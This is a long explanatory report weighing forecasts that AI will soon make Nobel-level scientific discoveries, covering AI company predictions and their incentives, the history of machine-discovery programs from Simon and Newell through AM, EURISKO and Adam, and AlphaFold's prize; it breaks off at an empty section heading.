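Omar Yaghi, one of the 2025 chemistry laureates, doubts that AI will shorten the wait much. Even a technique that immediately answers questions people have asked for 30 years has to prove that it is "not just a flash in the pan", Yaghi says in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026). AlphaFold seems to be a counterexample, since it did more or less what Yaghi describes and won after only four years, but it is a single, favourable case. Rodriques, who expects a prize-worthy AI discovery by 2030, thinks the most promising areas are materials science and treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Finding a use for a new material and showing that a treatment works in patients both take years. Yaghi's own prize, in materials, came 36 years after the first experiments, and that may be a better guide than AlphaFold to how long the discoveries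 Rodriques expects would wait for a prize.

The prize is therefore a poor test of any forecast with a near date. If the discovery that Clark expects in April 2027 arrived on time, its award would come in about 2053 in medicine or 2057 in chemistry, at the recent average lags. The lack of a prize by 2037 would be very weak evidence against Clark, because between 82 and 91 percent of prizes awarded after 1985 came more than ten years after the discovery. A prize would settle whether the discovery was important enough, but it would go to people and leave open how much the AI had contributed.

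The Nobel statutes keep nominations secret for at least 50 years, so they can't serve as an earlier signal than the prize itself. If somebody nominated an AI for a 2026 prize, historians could find out in 2076 at the earliest. Forecasts like Kitano's, which require only a discovery worthy of a Nobel, can be resolved without waiting for an award.

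## What have AI companies and startups predicted?

Most AI companies that give a date choose one between 2026 and 2030, at least twenty years before the Challenge's deadline. They usually describe an ability that AI will have or a product they intend to build, and few predict an actual discovery. It takes some work to see what these abilities and products would mean for science.

### Anthropic

On 6 March 2025 the company answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" as a system with four properties:

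- Its intellectual abilities equal or surpass those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among them biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface that a person doing digital work can use.
- It can work through a complex task for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

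Nobody has a test for the first property, and of the four example disciplines, only biology is close to a Nobel category.

Anthropic stated the forecast more confidently in the summary on its website than in the full submission. In the submission, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the summary, it expected that they "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei wrote in that essay only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. As of December 2026, the period given in each version has not yet ended.

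Clark made his Nobel forecast in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, according to HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026). He set the deadline at April 2027, though Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which follows The Guardian, gives it as "within 12 months". He also predicted that by December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their own successors without help.

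In the same list, Clark predicted that in November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to advancing science and to the spread of biological weapons. This came true, but it would have been hard to get wrong. Anthropic had already reported "concerning improvements" in one of its models' ability to support parts of bioweapons development in March 2025, and by October 2026 researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch.

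On 17 October Clark spoke again, to economists and finance officials at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. In the text of the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) argues that the "singularity" has begun. *Import AI 480* defines the singularity as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. In the speech, Clark gives no date for a Nobel-level discovery but claims that AI systems are "only a few short years" from inventing scientific equipment suited to their own ways of working.

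### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. This prediction came true at least in mathematics, where AI systems supplied the core ideas for solving several long-open problems. Altman did not say that the insights had to be important, so his correct prediction only modestly supports the forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries.

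OpenAI's two dated goals are about AI research itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Altman announced them in an October 2025 livestream: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That article describes them as aims, while The Information's account describes them as a "very specific prediction" by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The distinction matters a little because a company can reasonably aim for something it has only a modest chance of achieving.

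According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached the intern goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

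The measurements show a large change in how OpenAI works. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But these figures measure effort and spending. It is more relevant that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and an AI classifier judged which ones had succeeded. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' work, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI seems to have met its own fairly modest definition.

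The 2028 researcher would work on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), also under human supervision. Meeting that target would be little direct evidence of progress in physics, chemistry or medicine. It matters indirectly for the Nobel forecasts, because a system that improves AI could speed up AI's work in other fields.

### Google DeepMind and the startups

Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, is more cautious than Anthropic. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. One of his tests is whether a system given only the physics known in 1900 could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. That is much harder than solving a problem somebody has already stated.

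Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse and its spinoff startup, Edison Scientific, expects an AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. He and Clark are unusual in giving a date for a discovery of this importance. Other startups mostly describe what they are building. Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company, calls its combination of AI models and automated laboratories "scientific superintelligence." Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, announced in September 2025 that it was building AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to operate. Its goals include finding superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These goals have no deadlines, so they can't be proven wrong by a particular year.

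Their business plans are still informative. Lila and Periodic are spending heavily on laboratories, which suggests their founders don't think a clever enough model could do without experiments. Physical Superintelligence has started with theory instead. Clark reports that by the third day of a run using an unreleased Anthropic model, the company's system had a complete proof of a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008.

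| Forecast | Who does the work | Field | Deadline | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI with the abilities of Nobel winners | AI; no discovery specified | Most disciplines | Late 2026 or 2027 | The best systems still fall well short of laureates in most disciplines at the end of 2027 |
| Altman, June 2025: novel insights | AI; human role unspecified | Any | End of 2026 | No new insight from an AI by then; mathematics has already supplied some |
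| Hassabis, July 2025: artificial general intelligence | AI | All | 2030, at 50 percent | One miss cannot refute a forecast of even odds |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | AI, with people directing it | AI research | September 2026 | The system fails at well-defined tasks of a few days; OpenAI reports success |
| Rodriques, October 2025: Nobel-worthy discovery | AI alone | Any; he favours materials and medicine | 2030 | No such discovery by the end of that year |
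| Clark, May 2026: Nobel-winning discovery | People with an AI | Any Nobel science | April 2027 | No discovery that such a team made by then ever wins |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI researcher | AI, with people supervising | AI research | March 2028 | People still have to plan and steer most of the work |
| Clark, May 2026: AI designs its successor | AI alone | AI research | December 2028 | People still do an essential part of the design |
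| Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, 2025 | AI with automated laboratories | Life sciences, chemistry, materials, physics | None | Nothing, without a date |

### The case for short timelines

Clark gives the fullest argument for these dates, starting with how fast AI systems have improved at difficult scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best score rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems selected by mathematicians, it rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 94 percent. Clark sees no reason for the trend to stop, because performance grows somewhat predictably with computing power and data, and companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next data centres. He thinks this guarantees some further progress.

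The case Clark finds most striking is GPT-6 Astra's result on a test called TheoPhysEval. Physicists around the world contributed 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, so the OpenAI model could not simply have read the answers somewhere. Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, its output still identified some of the experts' answers as wrong. The experts checked, found subtle errors in several of their own calculations, and revised their answers. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists involved, did not know of anyone who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

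Some evidence also suggests that more capable models handle doubtful experiments better. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an agent has to measure how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent gets data from one heating experiment, can design up to four more, and uses a simulator to help interpret the results. It has to report each property with a 95 percent interval to show its uncertainty. In some runs the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample, and the agent isn't told. Only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. They checked where the simulator was accurate and relied on it accordingly. Older models failed at every setting. If this caution comes with general capability, developers may not need to work out how to build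 in each scientific virtue separately.

Clark adds that one general model does all of this. AlphaFold could only predict protein structures, so a similar advance in another field needed a new program. A general model can switch from mathematics to materials science, and can combine ideas from fields whose experts seldom read each other's papers. Improving that model could help every science at once.

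The most distinctive part of the argument is that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. Training a small group of new researchers takes ten to fifteen years and millions of dollars, whereas anyone with enough computing power can start another copy of a model immediately. Clark cites an estimate of about ten million scientists in the world and asks what will happen when they direct a billion virtual ones. Economists have found that good ideas are getting harder to find, so research needs ever more people to keep up the same pace. A huge supply of virtual researchers would be one way to meet that need.

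AI could make great discoveries without any one system being as brilliant as Einstein. If a virtual scientist were only a hundredth as likely as a human one to make a great discovery in a given year, a billion of them would still make about as many as all ten million human scientists. If the models also learn to improve themselves, as OpenAI intends and Clark expects by the end of 2028, both their number and their ability could increase.

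### What the case takes for granted

The evidence from 2026 makes this argument hard to dismiss as hype, but several of its steps are assumptions. One is that success on problems set by other people carries over to discovery. The TheoPhysEval physicists decided which 50 problems were worth solving, stated them precisely and believed that they had answers. GPT-6 Astra's corrections went beyond ordinary exam performance, but it was still working on somebody else's questions. Clark thinks that breakthroughs at the frontier test creativity, and expects an AI that succeeds there to generalise widely. That may well be right, but the scores he gives are from tests for which people had already chosen the problems.

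The arithmetic about a billion scientists also works only if their efforts add up. Human scientists differ in training, temperament and reading, and some pursue ideas that their colleagues think are silly. Copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If a thousand copies all try the same promising idea first, 999 of them contribute very little. Developers can give the copies different instructions, data and tools, but it isn't clear how much of the problem this solves. OpenAI, which had three times as much agent labour as human labour, says the overall pace of its research probably won't keep up with such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

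In the natural sciences, the most obvious bottleneck is physical work. Clark concedes this, saying that the world already has too few laboratories, large instruments and human scientists to oversee the work, even with only ten million researchers. Suppose a project spends 40 percent of its time on thinking and 60 percent on experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.6), however many virtual scientists were available.

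Clark proposes building much more laboratory capacity now, and a market for it is appearing. He mentions Petrichor, a startup that wants to run a biology laboratory as a service for AI models. An agent would request an experiment in plain language and receive the data without a human intermediary. Petrichor promises results "as quickly as the biology allows", but a more capable model can't make cells grow faster. Large instruments also take years to plan and build, so a building programme that starts in late 2026 can do little for a 2027 deadline and not much for a 2030 one.

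General models have uneven abilities, contrary to another assumption, that they are good at nearly everything a scientist does. On Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which the situation keeps changing while the model thinks, the best system passed 36 percent. Clark reports that strong models got closer to 70 or 80 percent when the clock was paused. This is a problem for Anthropic's 2025 forecast, which requires a system to handle every interface that a person can. It may matter less for theoretical work than for keeping an unstable experiment running.

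Finally, the argument can be circular. Anthropic has modelled a US economy that reaches $44 trillion by 2030, and Clark says growth on this scale implies new industries and inventions. But the model assumes that AI can complete a broad range of tasks autonomously and that businesses adopt it quickly. It shows what would follow from great scientific progress and isn't evidence that the progress will happen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) calls the wider economic payoff uncertain and cites an IMF staff note according to which infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains.

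These objections apply less to Clark's forecast for April 2027 than to his larger argument, because the forecast requires only one discovery and allows human help. Rodriques's forecast depends on nearly every step holding, though its deadline is almost four years later.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

Almost everyone in the table stands to gain financially if people believe their predictions. On 1 June 2026, twelve days after Clark's Oxford lecture, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale. The IMF speech came about a month before the shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised about $81 billion, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Forbes listed Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September,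 according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026).

Expectations on this scale depend on very large future sales. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue target at up to $200 billion a year by 2028. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* says the listing's price assumes that real scientific results will arrive. OpenAI has similar reasons to sound confident. It announced its research targets in the same livestream as a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. Startups such as Periodic and Lila have to persuade investors to pay for laboratories years before anyone can know what they will produce.

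The forecasts may still be sincere. Clark gave up a job as a technology reporter at Bloomberg in 2016, telling a colleague that AI was more important than anything else, when there was much less money in saying so. At Oxford, Clark said that slowing AI development would likely be a good thing if the world could do it in a coordinated way. That isn't an obvious sales pitch, although warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. People who expect AI to transform science soon are also more likely to join or found an AI company, so the belief may explain the financial interest as well as the other way round.

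Company insiders also have information that outsiders lack, because they see models months before release. Physical Superintelligence used one of these unreleased models to prove a conjecture. Ignoring insiders' forecasts because they own shares would discard some of the best-informed opinion available. It is more reasonable to give more weight to statements that could embarrass the speaker, such as Clark's prediction of a specific month, than to promises without a date or a definition.

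In a post on X on 15 August 2026, reproduced by Willison (2026), Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and that this was "totally on us". Ma (2026) reports that he also saw "early glimmers" of remarkable results in biology and medicine, and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were actual accomplishments.

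The concession is about benefits to the public, so it is compatible with the year's achievements in mathematics. It still counts against reading Anthropic's 2025 forecast as nearly fulfilled, because a country of geniuses ought to have produced something that Anthropic's chief executive would count as a public benefit. In November, however, Amodei made another sweeping medical forecast in a 42-minute video for prospective investors, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

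## How did earlier predictions of machine discovery fare?

Researchers were putting dates on machine discovery long before there were AI companies. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan large operations. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years:

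- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

The first two predictions are the easiest to check, and both had failed by the end of the ten years. A reply in the same journal, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, had proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for people making forecasts: "Never make negative predictions."

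### Forty years instead of ten

Simon and Newell were extrapolating from a handful of small programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their examples, including one program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played decent checkers. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The best was the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. Russell told Simon he was willing to believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by machinery". A logic journal rejected an article about the new proof because it listed the program as a co-author.

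The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon and Newell had expected progress to come from heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to ignore. Deep Blue used some of these, but its main strength was the enormous number of positions it could examine.

It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true. The usual candidate is a 1996 proof about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. If + stands for "or" and n for "not", two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and the third is:

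n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Neither man could prove the conjecture, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it too. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved that it would follow if every algebra obeying Robbins's equation contained two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how a program called EQP proved that such a pair always exists. McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and the program combined equations until it reached a contradiction. It finished on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor. McCune then used EQP's proof to guide a second program to a more detailed version, which a very simple checking program could verify.

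EQP's proof came 39 years after the speech, and it is doubtful whether it fulfilled the prediction. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton judged in 2002 that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important. EQP had proved an important statement, but Robbins had thought of it. The program Graffiti had produced conjectures about networks that mathematicians investigated in more than 60 papers, but it had not proved any of them. Other programs had both found and proved new results, such as very short sets of axioms for known algebras, but few people cared about these. The famous AI proofs of 2026 are clearly important, but they too answered questions that people had asked. On a looser reading, in which proving a theorem counts as discovering it, the prediction came true in 1996 or 2026, depending on how important the Robbins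 conjecture was.

Colton asked Simon what had gone wrong. Simon blamed the field for abandoning heuristics in favour of methods that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually but have too many possibilities to search on hard problems. Colton thought this was partly right and added two explanations. Most mathematicians were content with the software they had, so few used or improved theorem provers. Researchers had also put far more work into proving statements than into getting programs to suggest interesting ones.

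### Structures and laws

The systems that followed each handled one part of scientific work. In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford team led by the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg developed DENDRAL, which worked out the structures of unknown molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. DENDRAL searched through chemically possible structures and used chemists' rules about which bonds tend to break to predict the fragments each structure would produce.

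Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both contain two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so both have a mass of 46. Ethanol has a bond between its two carbons that breaks easily and leaves a fragment of mass 31. Dimethyl ether has no such bond because its oxygen sits between the carbons, so a strong signal at 31 points to ethanol. The number of possible structures grows rapidly with the size of the molecule, and the chemists' rules become essential for larger ones.

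King calls DENDRAL the first expert system, a program that reaches an expert's level in a narrow field by combining search with a large store of explicit knowledge. This modest claim has held up. It also implied that people would have to write down a comparable store of knowledge for each new field. An extension, Meta-DENDRAL, reduced this work somewhat by learning rules from example spectra.

BACON, by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Simon himself, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. When a new column came out constant, the program had a law. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P), needs only three steps. With distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years, the columns are:

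| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

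BACON's makers wanted to show that apparently creative steps in science can be ordinary search, and for this step they succeeded. But the search takes strikingly little cleverness because somebody has already chosen distance and time as the quantities to compare, measured them accurately, and left out the planets' colours and numbers of moons. Much of Kepler's achievement is in the first two columns of the table. King, too, values BACON for explaining part of discovery, not for the laws themselves, which scientists already knew.

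### AM and EURISKO

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 thesis at Stanford, was designed to invent concepts, a task that BACON left to people. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) explains that AM began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a form with blank fields for definitions, examples, generalisations and the like. The heuristics generated tasks, such as filling in a field, and attached reasons to them. AM kept a list of these tasks, scored each by its reasons, carried out the highest-scoring one, and added any resulting tasks to the list.

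In one run, after defining the divisors of a number, AM applied a heuristic for looking at extreme cases and collected numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. This unexpected pattern raised the score of "numbers with two divisors", which the user then renamed "primes". AM went on to conjecture, with no means of proving either claim, that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

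Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. Lenat concluded that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide an automated mathematician. He also reported a new result about numbers with unusually many divisors. But the longer AM ran, the further its concepts got from its starting ones, and the less useful its heuristics became.

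Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to fix this by inventing heuristics too. Its best-known success was in a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Most entrants built about 20 huge ships. EURISKO found loopholes, such as a tiny, agile ship that the enemy's big guns could not hit, so a fleet containing it could not lose outright. Lenat had entered 146 game concepts by hand, and each morning he went through the night's results, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

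Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied, which gave others nothing to build on. They used AM as their example because its techniques were obscure despite its performance. In the next article in the same journal, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown conceded that getting a program to learn heuristics had been much harder than expected, and credited much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics, so a small random change to a useful concept often gave another useful concept. Heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp, so when Lenat made the same kind of changes to them, the results were nearly always useless, and he had to design a new language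 for EURISKO.

This reply was better as an explanation of why AM worked than as an answer to the complaint about method. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) partly rebuilt AM and examined its most impressive step, from sets to numbers. One heuristic converted every set into a list of identical tokens, so that two sets of the same size became the same list. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and Haase thought the name supplied much of their meaning. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple kinds of similarity and worked only this once. This is awkward for Lenat, who had written that it would be unfair to give AM guidance useful in only one situation.

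By 1987 there were three published explanations for what AM could and couldn't do: its heuristics, its use of Lisp, and its lack of general knowledge about the world. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) pointed out that nobody had properly tested any of them. He suspected that the heuristics hardly mattered, because interesting concepts were so common in the space AM searched that blind search would have found them. A student at Carnegie Mellon had already rediscovered many of AM's concepts by brute force, including multiplication, square roots and logarithms. Dietterich called AM's behaviour a success but considered the work a methodological failure.

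### Adam

All these programs worked on data that people gave them or on worlds that existed only inside the computer. According to King, Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam, the yeast robot, went further and chose its own experiments to test its own hypotheses. King and colleagues published its main results in 2009.

Adam's software assigned a probability to each hypothesis about a yeast gene. It then chose experiments for which competing hypotheses predicted different results, so that the outcome could help distinguish between them.

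For example, suppose that two genes, A and B, are equally likely to make an enzyme. A growth test gives a certain result nine times in ten if the gene is A, and one time in ten if it is B. If that result appears, the probability of A becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and the software can choose the next experiment with these new odds.

Researchers found support in the literature for half of the hypotheses that Adam confirmed, which supports its accuracy but makes those findings less new. King's claim that Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own still seems fair, provided "on its own" covers only what happened after people had set up the problem. Adam also had an advantage over AM because its hypotheses could be tested by whether yeast grew, regardless of what its programmers thought, whereas the value of AM's results depended on people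 interpreting them generously.

### A forecast that was too slow

Recent experts have made the opposite mistake. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for forecasts about AI. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), includes a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

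The predicted event happened about a year later, in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast wasn't exactly wrong, since 60 percent means more likely than not. But a 60 percent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6 percent a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)), and most of the experts probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones. So the panel would have been very surprised to see it happen so soon.

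One error of this size could be chance, but the panel made a similar one about FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on this test by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts expected 90 percent or more. By October 2026, AI had scored above 90 percent. The two errors show that a large and varied group of experts can badly underestimate AI, but they are related, because both concern mathematics, and don't show that the panel is too cautious about biology or chemistry. Murphy and colleagues had contrasted the panel's forecasts with those of AI company leaders, who expected much faster progress and were closer in mathematics.

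### What the forecasters misjudged

The early optimists underestimated how much of the work people were doing. Robbins supplied the conjecture and Winker the shortcut, BACON's users chose the columns, and Lenat named the numbers and weeded out the bad heuristics. None of them hid this, but it is easy to overlook when the output is impressive. Success in one field didn't carry over to the next because people had to do their part again each time. The clearest case is AM, whose way of inventing concepts worked in elementary mathematics but failed almost completely when Lenat applied it to heuristics.

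In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced optimism about AI to early successes combined with a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief were true, a program that proved easy theorems would need only more speed and memory to prove hard ones. Dreyfus was right about the difficulties that followed. But programs that mostly searched more and faster eventually beat the best human chess players and proved the Robbins conjecture, so for problems with clear rules, the optimists were wrong mainly about how long it would take.

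Some obstacles turned out to be smaller than they looked. In 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a member of the DENDRAL team, concluded that discovery programs needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine" (quoted by Dietterich). They were probably right that the programs lacked general knowledge, but entering it by hand would have been daunting. Language models now learn much of it from text. The LEAP panel also seems to have overestimated how long AI would take to solve famous mathematics problems.

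This record says very little about whether the dates in the present forecasts are right. Conversable Economist concludes that the optimism of 1957 doesn't discredit later optimism, but that experts excited by their own progress may understate the difficulties. Adjusting the present forecasts by past errors gives conflicting results. The chess prediction took four times as long as predicted to come true. Stretching Clark's forecast by the same factor would move it from April 2027 to about the beginning of 2030, and Rodriques's would move from 2030 to about 2046. But the LEAP panel's event arrived in one year when the experts had been given fifteen, and a correction based on that would move both forecasts earlier. These are also a few famous cases, remembered partly because they were so wrong.

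Predictions that computers would help scientists have done well, while predictions that a machine would also find the question to work on have done badly. In 1979, for example, Lenat suggested that programs like AM might become assistants that work with scientists to plan and carry out research, which fairly describes today's co-scientists. This record favours Clark's forecast, which allows human help, over Rodriques's, which doesn't. But nearly all of these successes and failures come from games and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about Nobel-level work in a laboratory. The main exception is Adam, whose discoveries were small.

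## Is AI a tool or a scientist?

Some people who expect Nobel-level discoveries from AI think scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI as a very powerful instrument, while others think AI systems will run the research, with people at most setting the broad aims and funding it. Dario Amodei is in the second group. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes his vision of AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". In February 2026, Amodei was 90 percent confident that AI would do research at the level of Nobel laureates within ten years.

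Both sides appeal to AlphaFold, which is the closest AI has come to a Nobel Prize.

### What AlphaFold did

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, made from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply from the gene. To find the shape, they traditionally had to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, which could take years. Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 chemistry prize for work showing that the sequence can be enough to determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. It can't do this by trying every shape, because even if each link could take just three positions, a chain of 100 links would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

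AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, gets much of its information from evolution. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose positions 30 and 85 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a bulkier amino acid at position 30 may do harm unless a smaller one appears at position 85, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. Positions that change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

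The program then passes two tables to a neural network, which has learned by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit examples. One table holds the aligned sequences, the other holds information about every pair of positions, and the network repeatedly uses each to improve the other. Its design encourages the distances between positions to be consistent, since A can't be far from C if both are close to B. Another part of the network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. The program feeds this answer back into the network a few times, then outputs the structure with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

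AlphaFold depended on a great deal of earlier human work. Biochemists had posed the problem, experimenters had worked out the roughly 170,000 structures that the network learned from, and DeepMind's researchers had designed the network. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, provided the measure of success. As King notes, it tests predictions against structures that nobody has released yet. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was about 92 out of 100, and a score of about 90 roughly matches an experimental result.

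That left the program to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which nobody could do reliably. It has since predicted almost 200 million structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined in more than fifty years, according to 经济观察报's *AI做科研，走过概念期* (2026).

### Two prizes in two days

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold. Nobel's will allows the chemistry prize to reward a "discovery or improvement", and here the Academy rewarded a method. People invented that method, so they would probably have won the prize even if machines were eligible. Few if any of the 200 million structures AlphaFold has predicted would have earned a prize on their own.

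Baker's half of the prize fits this reading. In 2003 his group used its program Rosetta to design a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and nobody seems to have thought Rosetta deserved a share. Hassabis took a similar view of AlphaFold. In a recorded call after the news, he spoke of "the best scientists paired with these kinds of tools", according to *The Science Acceleration* (2026).

The physics prize, announced a day before the chemistry prize, rewarded John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks themselves, mostly from the 1980s. Hopfield's network stored patterns as states of low energy, so a damaged pattern would settle into the nearest stored one. Hinton and colleagues used statistical physics to build a network that learned from examples. These networks were ancestors of AlphaFold's, but they had not solved a famous problem in physics. Neither prize, then, is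 evidence that an AI can do science, though the chemistry prize does show that people can do excellent science by building one.

### The case for the tool

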